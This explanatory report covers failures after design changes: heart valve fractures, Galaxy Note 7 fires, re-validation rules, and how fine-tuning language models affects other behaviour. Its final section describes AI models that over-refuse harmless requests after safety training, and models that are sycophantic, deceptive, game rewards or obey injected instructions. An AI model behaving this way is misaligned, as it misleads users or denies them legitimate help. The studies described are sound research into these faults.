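| After June 1982 | 9 |

The last figure is less reliable than the others. The first two come from a Dutch study, which included too few of the later valves to give a rate, so the FDA used an older estimate for those. The Dutch study found risks about four times as high as older estimates for valves of this kind. If the 9 was also too low by a factor of four, the real figure was 36, and the later valves were no better than the earliest ones.

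Shiley had recalled the unimplanted valves from the worst period. *Late strut fracture in a Björk-Shiley valve prosthesis* (Sacks, Northeast and Watkins, 1984) predicted a fracture rate of 0.3 per cent for valves from that period. The FDA later estimated their risk at about 1 per cent a year.

Kallewaard, Algra and Van Der Graaf (1996), in *Welder identity, weld date, and the risk of outlet strut fracture*, followed all 2,266 Dutch patients with convexo-concave valves for an average of 9.4 years and recorded 46 fractures. Among 60-degree valves, those welded from 1981 to 1984 broke at a rate of 0.22 per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.04 for those welded earlier. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 0.13 to 0.34 and 0.01 to 0.10, don't overlap.

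British researchers found nearly the same ratio. In *Outlet strut fracture of Björk Shiley convexo concave heart valve*, Omar, Morton and colleagues (2001) followed 2,977 patients with 3,325 valves, some for 18 years, and recorded 56 fractures. Valves made from 1981 to 1984 were four times as likely to break as earlier ones (confidence interval 2 to 12). The risk rose by 40 per cent for each unit increase in the fracture rate of other valves from the same batch. A valve's batch should have made no difference if every valve had matched the drawing equally well.

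But the risk also depended on the patient. Omar and colleagues found that it fell by 4 per cent with each year of age, so a patient 20 years older than another had less than half the risk. An extra half a square metre of body surface raised the risk fivefold. A patient's age and build can't weaken a strut before surgery, so they more likely affect how hard the heart drives the disc against it, which is the load in the stress-strength model. The effect of valve size changed over the years, as the extra risk of the 31 and 33 mm valves shrank and the risk of the 23 mm valves grew.

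The risk of fracture may also have depended on who welded the valve. Public Citizen's *Need for Renotification to Patients With the Bjork-Shiley Convexo-Concave Valve* (1994), a letter from an American consumer group to the FDA, reprints a study by the Dutch surgeon Bas de Mol and his colleagues. They examined 24 valves that had shown no sign of a fault before surgeons removed them, either as a precaution or during other heart operations. Seven had one broken leg. Shiley had records of who welded 20 of the 24. Worker number 2295 had welded ten, and six of those had a broken leg, compared with one of the ten welded by other people.

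If the welder made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 6 per cent of the time. Number 2295 may also have worked mostly on the riskier models or during the bad period. Kallewaard and her colleagues allowed for such factors in the larger Dutch study and found no statistically significant difference between welders. They concluded that the welder's identity doesn't contribute to the risk. That is a little too strong, because they knew the welder for only 52 per cent of the valves. They probably had about two dozen fractures to compare and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

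Weld defects were a less likely cause of the strut fractures than they had seemed. Wenzel and colleagues (1999), in *Welding metallurgy's putative influence on Bjork-Shiley convexo-concave valve outlet strut failures*, cut up 60 valves, some broken and some intact, and examined them under an electron microscope. Every fracture had started on the side of the strut that bending stretches, and 17 per cent had started outside the weld. Tiny pores were equally common in broken and intact valves. Patches where the alloy's elements had separated were more common in intact valves, and usually lay away from the path of any crack. Only one valve had a flaw that might have helped to start a crack, a hole 0.038 mm across in a strut that was also under high stress.

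These results are compatible with the effects of batch and date if production varied in a way that changed the load on the strut but left no mark in the weld, as a slightly different bend in the strut could. *Pressure distribution near the occluders and impact forces on the outlet struts* (1996) offers some support, because it reports that the disc hit the strut with significantly different force in four valves under identical laboratory conditions. An expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Reliability of Heart Valve Test Disputed* testified that valves that closed abnormally put ten times the expected stress on the strut. The FDA could not confirm that this predicted fractures.

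Load and flaws also combine. Koppenhoefer, Crompton and Dydo (2007), in *Prediction of Failure in Existing Heart Valve Designs*, concluded that a small subset of the valves may have operated close to the boundary between safety and failure. A long crack in the valve's cobalt alloy grows only if a quantity called ΔK exceeds about 4.5. Leaving out a correction for the crack's shape,

ΔK = Δσ × √(πa)

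where Δσ is the swing in stress at each heartbeat, in megapascals, and a is the depth of the crack in metres. To take invented stresses, a crack 0.05 mm deep has a ΔK of 3.8 if the stress swings by 300 megapascals, so it stays as it is. At 400 megapascals ΔK is 5.0 and the crack grows until the leg breaks. Very short cracks can grow at lower values than this, so the real boundary is less sharp.

Altering finished valves may have increased their risk of fracture. De Mol and colleagues explain that Shiley built some large valves to open to 60 degrees and later modified them to open to 70. These had an annual fracture risk of 1.4 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent for large valves originally built to open to 70 degrees.

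Shiley and the government agreed in 1990 that nobody had established the precise cause. The best summary of the evidence may be what an FDA engineer, Daniel Chwirut, told Congress that year. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Admits Agency Was Too Slow in Acting on Faulty Heart Devices* reports that he called the valve a "marginal design" that would work properly only with "an almost perfect manufacturing operation". On this view, the design and the factory were jointly to blame, because a design with more margin would have tolerated the same manufacturing variation.

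### Did the new valve prevent clots?

The FDA left the valve on the market for years because it believed that fewer clots made up for the broken struts. According to an internal FDA report described in the Los Angeles Times' *Report States Shiley Misled FDA on Heart Valve Defects*, between 1 and 4 per cent of patients with artificial valves had clotting complications each year, while fewer than 0.13 per cent had a fracture.

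The reasoning was sound if the benefit was real. If two thirds of fractures were fatal, a fracture rate of 0.13 per cent meant about 9 deaths a year among 10,000 patients. If one clotting complication in ten was also fatal, the new valve had to prevent about 90 complications a year to offset these deaths. That is less than a quarter of all clotting complications if the usual rate was 4 per cent, but nearly all of them if it was 1 per cent.

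However, some valves were much worse than the average. Each year, about 109 of every 10,000 large mitral valves from the bad period broke, causing about 73 deaths. To offset those deaths, the redesign would have had to prevent 730 complications, but even at the highest rate only 400 occurred. Patients with these valves were therefore worse off, even if Shiley was right about clots.

By early 1986 the FDA had concluded from new statistical analyses that the valve had no advantage in clotting. In a later internal report, it said that the claimed benefit "could not be substantiated" and accused Shiley of relying on insufficient and incomplete data. Pfizer, which owned Shiley, vigorously disputed the report. The lack of proof did not rule out a benefit, and some surgeons had reported large drops in clotting after they switched to the new valve. But these before-and-after comparisons can mislead,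 because surgical technique and the use of blood-thinning drugs may have changed at the same time.

Shiley withdrew the valve in 1986, but it couldn't as easily recall the valves already implanted in patients. Blot and colleagues found that replacing a valve was typically far more dangerous than leaving it in place. Only a small percentage of patients, mostly younger men, could expect to live longer if they had it replaced.

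### The Monostrut

Shiley's next design, the Monostrut valve, introduced in 1982, removed the weld by making the outlet strut and the ring from a single piece of metal. A company spokesman said in 1990 that no strut had failed in any of the 65,000 Monostrut valves in patients.

By then the convexo-concave valves had been in use for longer, and 389 of about 85,700 had failed. At that rate, 295 of 65,000 Monostruts would have failed. Even if their shorter time in use had cut this to a tenth, about 30 should have failed, so chance can't explain why none did. The figures came from the manufacturer, which had an interest in them, but later evidence is consistent with them. Matsuda and Koyama removed a Monostrut from an 80-year-old man after 40 years because tissue had grown beneath it, and found no mechanical damage. They report that nobody has described a mechanical failure of this model.

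Removing the weld would not by itself have prevented the fractures that Wenzel and colleagues traced to metal outside the weld. The Monostrut also has a thicker strut of a different shape, so it's impossible to say how much of the improvement came from removing a variable production step and how much from a stronger design. But the new valve no longer depended on workers making two tiny welds correctly on every valve.

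### Samsung's Galaxy Note 7

Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 smartphone on 19 August 2016. Two weeks later it stopped sales and offered to replace the 2.5 million phones it had made, because some had caught fire. It had confirmed 35 cases and estimated that 24 phones in a million were affected.

The phone's batteries came from two suppliers, which news reports identified as Samsung SDI and Amperex Technology (ATL). The phones that caught fire had SDI batteries, so Samsung fitted the replacements with ATL batteries. ATL's battery was already in some phones on sale, so the change seemed low-risk. On 5 October a replacement phone filled an airliner with smoke at the gate in Louisville, Kentucky. After more fires, Samsung ended production on 11 October.

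Samsung then had about 700 engineers charge and discharge more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries until they reproduced the fires. It published the results in January 2017, along with those of outside investigators. A lithium-ion battery contains two electrodes rolled up with a thin film that keeps them apart. If they touch, current rushes through the contact and the battery can overheat and burn.

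In the SDI batteries, the outer pouch left too little room at one corner, which bent the negative electrode. In some ATL batteries, welding left tall, sharp burrs on the positive electrode's tab that could pierce the separator film and reach the negative electrode. Some also lacked insulating tape. News reports at the time said that ATL's early batteries had been sound, and that the burrs appeared after Samsung ordered millions more for the replacement phones.

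A battery engineer would count the pierced film as a new failure mode, because redesigning the pouch would not have fixed the burrs. Samsung had replaced a poor design with a better one, but manufacturing defects cancelled the benefit.

Ordinary testing had little chance of catching either fault. If 24 phones in a million burn within a few weeks, a test of 1,000 phones for that long has a 2.4 per cent chance of including one that burns. Samsung would need to test about 125,000 phones for a 95 per cent chance. X-raying and dismantling batteries can reveal a bent electrode or a burr before anything burns, and Samsung added both to its routine checks. Its later phones have had no comparable series of fires.

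### Why prototypes may not represent production

Technicians usually build prototypes slowly, with carefully chosen parts, and correct anything that looks wrong. The factory then makes the same design faster, with different tools and more people, and often with materials from several suppliers. Tools wear out, experienced workers leave, and a supplier may change an ingredient, as happened with the adhesive in the Shuttle's booster joints. Prototypes can therefore be stronger on average, and vary less in strength, than the units customers receive.

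Testing more prototypes from the same batch doesn't reveal variation between batches. Suppose one production batch in ten is bad and every unit in a bad batch fails the test. Testing 30 units from a single batch will miss the problem nine times in ten, and so will testing 3,000. Testing one unit from each of 30 batches will miss it only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). AI developers take a similar risk when they test only one training run.

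ATL's battery shows that even units already on sale may not represent later ones. Engineers relying on an earlier test have to check what has changed in the factory since, including production speed, and may have to requalify the process.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a prototype's failure as a manufacturing defect. One convexo-concave valve broke during testing, before the FDA approved the design. According to Testing Treatments, the failure was blamed on a defective weld and the cause was never fully investigated. Even one fracture in a small test was a serious warning. In a test of 500 valves, a design that breaks once in 100,000 would have a 0.5 per cent chance of producing at least one fracture, while one that breaks as often as this valve eventually did would have a 97 per cent chance. A bad weld was also no reason to discount the result, because Shiley planned to weld the commercial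 valves too.

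## How are engineered systems re-validated after a change?

Engineers re-validate a changed system by working out what the change could affect, deciding which old evidence still applies, and gathering new evidence where it doesn't. Regulators approve many changes to aircraft and medical devices, while American chemical plants mostly approve their own. The steps are similar in all three fields, but hardly anyone has measured how many new faults they prevent.

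### Listing the differences

Engineers first list every difference between the old version and the new one. The list should include anything else that changed at the same time as the fix, such as the grade of steel. They also record the fault that the change is meant to remove and the evidence about its cause, because if they don't know the cause, they can't tell which test would show that the fix worked.

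Toyota uses design review based on failure mode (DRBFM), a method that starts from such a list. Tatsuhiko Yoshimura, who developed it with the company, believed that design problems arise when people change a design that already works. *Design review based on failure mode to visualise reliability problems* (Shimizu, Otsuka and Noguchi, 2010) presents the method as a way to make problems visible while a mechanical product is still in development.

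The worksheet resembles the one for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part could fail and what would follow. ReliaSoft's *Design Reviews Based on Failure Mode (DRBFMs)*, a software maker's help page, explains that DRBFM usually covers only the changes and the "points of concern" they raise. Most users do an FMEA of the original design first. For the bracket that an engineer thickened from 3 mm to 6 mm, a simplified worksheet might look like this:

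| Difference | What relied on the old version | Concern | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bracket weighs 3 kg instead of 1.5 kg | The panel holds up the bracket and pump | The force on the panel rises to 275 newtons and the panel cracks | Use 4.5 mm steel and measure the strain in the panel on rough roads |
| The steel is twice as thick | The factory's press bends the steel | The outside of the bend cracks in the press | Make the bend gentler and cut up samples from the production line |
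| The bolts pass through 3 mm more steel | The nuts grip the ends of the bolts | The nuts grip too little thread and shake loose | Fit longer bolts and check the nuts after a vibration test |
| The bracket lasts more than a year | Mechanics replaced the pump whenever the bracket cracked | Pumps stay in service until their bearings fail | Run some pumps until their bearings wear out |

The bolts and the pump have not changed, so an engineer who looked only at the new bracket would probably miss the last two concerns. Colleagues from testing, production and servicing therefore check the worksheet for gaps with the designer. *Design Review Based on Failure Modes (DRBFM)* (2023), published by the engineering standards body SAE, also recommends that companies use what they learn to update their guidelines for design, testing and production.

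A design review depends on someone thinking of the right concern. *Empirical Consideration of Predicting Chain Failure Modes in Product Structures* (Otsuka, Takiguchi and colleagues) observes that engineers rely heavily on experience to predict how one part's failure leads to another's. It proposes a modified form of Design Review Based on Failure Mode (DRBFM) that starts from a model of how the product normally works, so that reviewers can compare the change with it.

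### Tracing what the change affects

In July 2026 a committee that advises the FAA proposed a systematic way to trace a change through an aircraft. In the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), it asks manufacturers to put every part and function into one of four categories:

- Directly affected: engineers have deliberately changed it.
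- Indirectly affected: it is the same as before, but it now experiences different conditions, such as a higher load.
- Undetermined: engineers can't yet tell whether its conditions have changed.
- Unaffected: its conditions are the same as before.

Engineers have to investigate every undetermined part. They can leave a part out of re-validation only if they show that its conditions are unchanged. Otherwise, they must treat it as indirectly affected.

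The committee gives the example of an airliner with a new wing. The change directly affects the wing and indirectly affects the part of the fuselage that holds it, because the new wing pulls on that part differently. The effect on the fuselage further forward and aft is undetermined, so engineers might fit strain gauges there and fly the aircraft. If the readings match those from the old design, they have found the edge of the affected area. If not, they have to look further along the fuselage.

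The committee wants manufacturers to widen the affected area when a safety requirement applies to the whole aircraft, because tracing loads and wires doesn't reveal every hazard. For example, a new cockpit display may physically affect only its mounting and wiring, but a false reading on it could mislead the pilots or disrupt other systems.

The categories also determine which earlier evidence still holds. All of the evidence for an unaffected part does. Engineers have to show again that an affected part is safe, but they may use an old test if it covered the new conditions. With the 4.5 mm bracket, for example, the panel has to withstand 237.5 newtons, so an old test at 250 newtons is still useful. The committee insists that the panel would still count as affected. Otherwise, nobody might check it again when a later change raised the load to 260 newtons.

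### How many tests are enough?

After a change, engineers repeat the test that exposed the original fault and test everything the change could affect. They should set the pass mark beforehand, because it is tempting to excuse a poor result after months of work on a fix.

Many tests have only two outcomes, such as whether a valve opens. If a valve fails to open with probability p, the chance that it opens n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers choose n so that this chance is no more than 0.05:

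n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1 per cent, n is 298.1, so engineers need 299 trials without a failure. For 0.1 per cent they need 2,995. n is approximately 3/p, where p is the failure rate.

"95 per cent confidence" means that a valve with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that a valve that passes has a 95 per cent chance of having a failure rate below 1 per cent. That chance also depends on how many of the designs engineers test are bad.

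The test can also reject good designs. A valve that fails once in 1,000 trials is ten times better than the 1 per cent requirement, but it still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Engineers can decide in advance to allow one failure, but they then need 473 trials.

The formula assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure and that one result doesn't affect another. If engineers test a single valve 299 times, they learn about that valve but little about the next one from the factory. The formula also assumes that they notice every failure and don't repeat the test until they pass. Suppose a valve fails 1 per cent of the time, and after each failed test engineers make an adjustment that has no effect. If they can run the 299-trial test up to ten times, they have about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once.

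A test result applies only to the conditions tested. Suppose a vehicle makes 5 per cent of its trips on rough roads, where a part fails on one trip in five, and the part never fails elsewhere. The part's overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 per cent of trips. If engineers test it on 299 trips chosen at random from real use, it has only a 5 per cent chance of completing them all without failing. If all 299 trips are on smooth roads, it is certain to pass, and engineers would learn no more about rough roads from 299,000 such trips.

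Testing each condition separately soon requires a great many trials. A machine with ten on-off settings has 1,024 combinations, so 299 trials of each would take more than 300,000 trials. Very rare failures are even harder to test for. Engineers usually aim to keep catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems below one in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. They therefore combine tests with calculations, which are reliable only if their assumptions are sound.

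### Production, staged release and a way back

Because factory units can be weaker than prototypes, engineers also re-qualify the production process. They test units from the production line, preferably from several batches, and check that new tools and suppliers can consistently produce parts with the required dimensions.

SAE's guidebook *Design Review Based on Failure Modes (DRBFM)* (2012) describes a companion method in which engineers examine products after a test, whether they passed or failed, for signs of trouble that could appear later in a product's life or in units that the factory makes slightly differently. For example, a valve that opened 299 times may have a hinge too worn to last another 299.

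A staged release limits the harm from anything the tests missed. Suppose a company plans to send a fix to 100,000 machines and starts with 1,000. If the fix makes one machine in 200 fail within a month, about five fail in the first stage, instead of 500 in a full release. But if it makes only one in 10,000 fail, there is a 90 per cent chance that none fail in the first stage. A short first stage also misses faults that take years to develop.

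Companies should decide in advance what would make them stop rolling out a change. They also need records of which units have the change. Hawaiian Airlines said these records were missing for the A320neo's engine parts.

Software changes are usually the easiest to reverse, because a company can often reinstall the old version. But the old version may not be able to read files saved by the new one, so engineers should test the reversal too. Some changes, such as the switch to the convexo-concave heart valve, cannot be safely reversed.

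### When does a change need fresh approval?

The FAA approves each aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. It adopted its current approach to changed designs in 2000. According to the US Department of Transportation, manufacturers at the time were designing fewer new products and making more changes to old ones.

eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, the government's online text of the rule as of August 2026, divides changes into minor and major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that matters to safe flight, and the FAA may approve it before seeing any data. All other changes are major. For these, the manufacturer must supply data and show that the change and the areas it affects meet the safety standards.

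Safety standards improve over time, and a changed aircraft must normally meet the edition in force on the day the manufacturer applies for approval. The manufacturer may use an older edition for areas that the change doesn't affect, or if the FAA finds that the change as a whole isn't "significant". A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold. Even for a significant change, the FAA can allow an older standard where the latest would be impractical or add little to safety. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Extension Charter* (2026) explains that an aircraft needs a new type certificate if the change is so extensive that the manufacturer would have to re-examine almost everything.

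The rule has no general exemption for urgent repairs. When the FAA orders airlines to correct an unsafe condition and finds that this requires a new design, the manufacturer still has to submit that design for approval.

US companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals decide on changes themselves, without sending each one to a regulator. OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator, requires them to have written procedures for managing changes. The Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel rule, which CustomsMobile's *Management of change* reproduces. Before making any change, a company must consider the technical basis for it, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. Duration matters because people may take less care over a change they consider temporary.

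The chemical rules exempt a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as one that satisfies the design specification. The bent pipe at Flixborough would not have qualified, because it replaced a reactor. But a harmful change can qualify if the specification omits a relevant requirement. The plastic temperature sensor that failed to earth its neighbour in a diesel engine would have counted as a replacement in kind if the specification had mentioned only temperature.

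The manufacturer of a medical device first judges each change itself. It must generally apply to the FDA again if the change affects what the device is for or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. It may have to do so even if no one has shown that the change does harm.

Small changes can add up to a very different product even if each one looks harmless. The FAA therefore considers a change together with all relevant earlier ones when it decides whether the change is significant. The committee's 2026 report recommends going further for the most extensive changes by comparing the new aircraft with a fixed reference design. A manufacturer could adopt a newer reference design only after showing that the whole aircraft met a single edition of the standards. The FAA doesn't have to accept this recommendation. In chemical plants, companies must update their hazard analysis at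 least every five years, which gives them a chance to notice accumulated changes.

### Predetermined change control plans

Developers of medical AI may want to retrain a model every few months, and submitting a new application each time would be slow. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA approves specified future changes when it approves the device. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

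The plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Suppose a program checks photographs of skin for signs of cancer. The manufacturer might propose to retrain it for new cameras, and commit to releasing each new version only if it detects at least 95 per cent of the cancers in a test set. The manufacturer couldn't then use the plan to release a version that detected 94 per cent.

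The FDA's December 2024 edition calls for testing the model on held-out data, generally from several sites that did not supply training data. Otherwise, the model might score well because it has learned the quirks of one hospital's equipment.

The FDA's guidance on AI for medical devices isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an approved plan can end up selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

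The rules also limit gradual drift. Many devices reach the American market because their makers show they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, makers must compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. They can use a later version only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application.

These plans suit improvements better than corrections, because a manufacturer can't specify a repair for a fault it doesn't know about. It can plan to retrain a model whose accuracy falls, but if the model fails in an unexpected way, the repair will often need a new application. Even so, the idea is spreading. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists guidance on plans for all medical devices, and RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an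 international regulators' forum has finalised principles for other countries.

### Full or targeted re-testing?

After a change, engineers can repeat every test or only the tests of parts the change could affect. Targeted re-testing is quicker but relies on engineers having traced the effects correctly. Full re-testing can catch an effect they overlooked, but only if an existing test covers it. No existing test covered the repeated keys from Debian's encryption software, for example.

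Full re-testing also takes time, during which the original fault may continue to do harm. Suppose a fault in a medical pump injures two patients a month, and that targeted tests of the fix would take one month and full tests six. Full testing would then allow about ten more injuries from the old fault. Suppose also that 5 per cent of fixes introduce a serious new fault, and that targeted tests catch 60 per cent of these faults while full tests catch 80 per cent. Full testing would then catch a serious new fault that targeted tests would miss in only 0.05 × 0.2 = 1 per cent of fixes. To justify the ten extra injuries, such a fault would have to injure an average of 1,000 patients before anyone corrected it.

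If the old fault injured only one patient every ten years, it would cause about 0.04 injuries during the extra five months. Full testing would then be worthwhile even if a missed fault injured just five patients.

How much testing to finish before releasing a correction also depends on whether people can stop using the product in the meantime. The 737 MAX was grounded, so regulators could take 20 months over the correction to MCAS without risking passengers' lives, though at great financial cost. Hospitals with no replacement for a faulty pump can't wait so easily. They may be better off with targeted tests, followed by a staged release, with the remaining tests done during the first stage.

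Slow review can also do harm when nothing has obviously gone wrong. MedDeviceGuide, a trade guide, argues that months of review can leave patients with an outdated AI model. That is plausible, but the harm depends on how much better the new model is, which the developer may not know before testing it.

The FDA is considering a similar trade-off for devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asked in August whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Monitoring helps only if someone can recognise a wrong answer, and the agency acknowledges in its discussion paper that some users can't.

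Even when engineers have good reasons to choose targeted tests, they should decide what a change affects without considering cost. The FAA's committee had originally let practicality influence the size of the affected area. After aviation authorities from several countries objected, the committee revised its proposal so that a manufacturer first identifies everything the change affects, then asks for an exception where meeting the latest standard would be impractical. This lets the regulator see what the manufacturer wants to leave out.

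### Do these procedures reduce faults?

There is little direct evidence that DRBFM reduces faults. AIAG, an automotive industry group, claims in *More Robust Design Review Reduces Launch Spills (DRBFM)* that the method reduces faults in newly launched products, and lists General Motors and John Deere among the participating companies. But this is the industry's own claim, not an independent comparison. Companies that adopt DRBFM may also spend more on testing or have more experienced engineers, so a lower fault rate wouldn't show that DRBFM caused it.

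A fair comparison of fixes made with and without a re-validation procedure would need a large sample. If 5 per cent of fixes normally introduce a new fault and the procedure halves that rate, researchers would need about 900 fixes in each group for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. Few manufacturers make that many comparable fixes, and fewer would agree to skip the procedure for half of them. Large software projects could run such a study more easily.

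Testing can find new faults before customers do, as it did with the Space Shuttle's broken nozzle ring. But formal rules aren't enough. The FAA's changed-product rule was already in force when Boeing developed the 737 MAX as a change to an existing type.

Regulators are revising the rules for re-validation without good estimates of how many faults each step prevents. In June 2026 the FAA (2026) proposed new certification standards for airliners, which it expects to save time and money on new and changed designs while keeping them at least as safe. It could test that expectation by recording how many approved changes later need correcting and comparing the rates before and after the new standards take effect.

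## Does fine-tuning a model to fix one behaviour damage others?

Fine-tuning a model for one purpose often changes behaviour that its developers meant to leave alone. The damage ranges from losing a point or two on a test to losing most of its ability to follow instructions. The severity depends largely on whether the developers looked for the damage and trained against it.

Only some of the evidence comes from real corrections, in which researchers trained a known fault out of a model and checked what else had changed. In other studies, researchers taught models new facts or a friendlier tone, which uses the same procedure but usually isn't meant to fix anything. In still others, they trained bad behaviour on purpose to see how far it would spread. These last experiments show what damage fine-tuning can do, but not how often a well-meant correction causes such damage.

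### Teaching a model new facts

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three small chatbot models on 9,600 questions and answers about energy and engineering, and separately on 9,600 about recent biomedical research. They then compared the six retrained models with the originals on five general tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
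| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check, such as writing in lower case | −44.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Solve reasoning problems | −36.0 |
| HumanEval+ | Write short programs | −30.5 |
| MATH-500 | Solve mathematics problems | −28.0 |
| MMLU | Choose among four answers to an exam question | −0.4 |

The first four scores fell by 35 points on average, while MMLU barely changed. Unlike the other tests, MMLU didn't require the model to write anything. The researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the four options. A developer who ran only this test would have thought the training had done no harm.

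The models had learned to give short answers. Their training answers averaged about 30 tokens (words or fragments of words), whereas the original models' answers to general requests averaged about 340. After training, the typical reply to an IFEval request shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter in lower case urging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence and ignored the lower-case rule. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of answers that the scoring program couldn't read rose from 6 to 45 per cent. The models may therefore have kept much of the ability they seemed to lose, but that doesn't help a user who gets an inadequate reply.

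Shi and colleagues prevented most of the damage with a form of replay. Before training, the original model answered 9,600 general requests. During training, they minimised

error on the new facts + 0.25 × drift on the old answers

Drift measures how far the retrained model's predictions have moved from the original's. At each point in an old answer it equals the sum, over every possible next word, of

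p₀ × ln(p₀ / p)

where p₀ is the original model's probability for that word and p is the retrained model's. Suppose the original gives "Dear" a probability of 0.8 and "Please" 0.2. If the retrained model gives them 0.5 each, the drift is 0.19. If it swaps them, the drift is 0.83.

Replay reduced the average decline across all five tests from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts just as well. But when the researchers applied the same penalty to the biomedical and engineering answers instead, IFEval still fell by 43 points, because the penalty protects a model's behaviour mainly in the situations where it is applied. The decline was also more than twice as large when the replayed answers to the general requests came from another author rather than from the model itself.

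The general tests resemble the replayed requests, so these results can't show whether replay would protect a behaviour that those requests didn't cover. Shi and colleagues say they didn't test safety behaviour. All three models were also small, with about 4 billion weights or fewer.

### Training for warmth

Developers might well make a chatbot warmer in response to complaints, for example that it sounds cold. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five language models to give warmer answers and compared each with its original. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on questions where a mistake could matter, such as medical ones. The problem was worst when users sounded vulnerable.

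The warm models also became more sycophantic, meaning they agreed with users at the expense of the truth. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) put the increase at 40 per cent in a summary for their institute. This is relative, so a model that used to endorse 20 false beliefs in 100 would now endorse 28. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm one might describe coughing as an interesting response to a heart attack.

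An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), uses a statistical model to estimate how warmth training and a user's stated belief, separately and together, affect the chance of a wrong answer. Warmth training made the models less accurate on plain questions, with an estimated effect of 0.106. The effect was about twice as large, at 0.220, when the question included the user's belief.

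The researchers also retrained some of the models to sound cold. The cold models made far fewer mistakes than the warm ones, so retraining alone doesn't explain the errors. The warm models still did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so, as with the factual training, a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

The extra errors are a regression by the definitions used for the bracket. Sycophancy is less clearly a new failure mode, because the original models also sometimes agreed with false beliefs.

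### Corrections with checks for side effects

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, provides the best evidence that a correction can leave most other behaviour intact. Working in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic, they chose ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination (making claims that a source doesn't support) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise).

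For each fault, five copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 searched for a way to train it out of a smaller model with 2 to 7 billion weights. For up to 48 hours, they proposed methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip and compared results. They saw the scores on three to five tests, but not the questions. They never saw a further, held-out test.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

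share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.70 closes a quarter of the gap to 1.00. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so a method couldn't win by doing well on just one.

The leading method beat the original model on the held-out test for all ten faults. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then had another AI model play a user who tried to provoke each fault, and rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, and the best method for sycophancy closed only about 26 per cent of the gap.

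To limit side effects, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered scores on MMLU, IFEval or GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). MMLU scores stayed level or rose for eight of the ten winning methods, and GSM8K scores did so for seven. The largest reported drop in mathematics, 10 points, came from the correction for reward hacking. IFEval scores fell for all ten methods, with drops of 9.5 to 12 points for five.

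The corrections probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. None of the IFEval drops was statistically significant, but the check was weak. It used 200 requests and would reject a method only if the score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten scores fell, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the corrections had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall. The results aren't fully independent, because the ten corrections used only five models and the same requests, but even five independent falls would happen only about 3 per cent of the time.

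Correcting one fault can worsen another. In two larger experiments, on models with 32 and 72 billion weights, the automated researchers tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. All ten improved in 116 of 340 attempts on the smaller model and 141 of 227 on the larger. Help with harmful requests was the problem that most often got worse, in 135 attempts on the smaller model and 51 on the larger, but usually only slightly. A check for significant worsening in any of the ten rejected two attempts on the smaller model and none on the larger.

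The more serious trade-off was with helpfulness. A model can avoid many kinds of harm by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. On the smaller model, the best attempt that passed every check scored 21.6, while one that refused too often scored 48.0. Excessive refusal accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. On the larger model, the four highest-scoring attempts refused too much and had also become worse at school mathematics.

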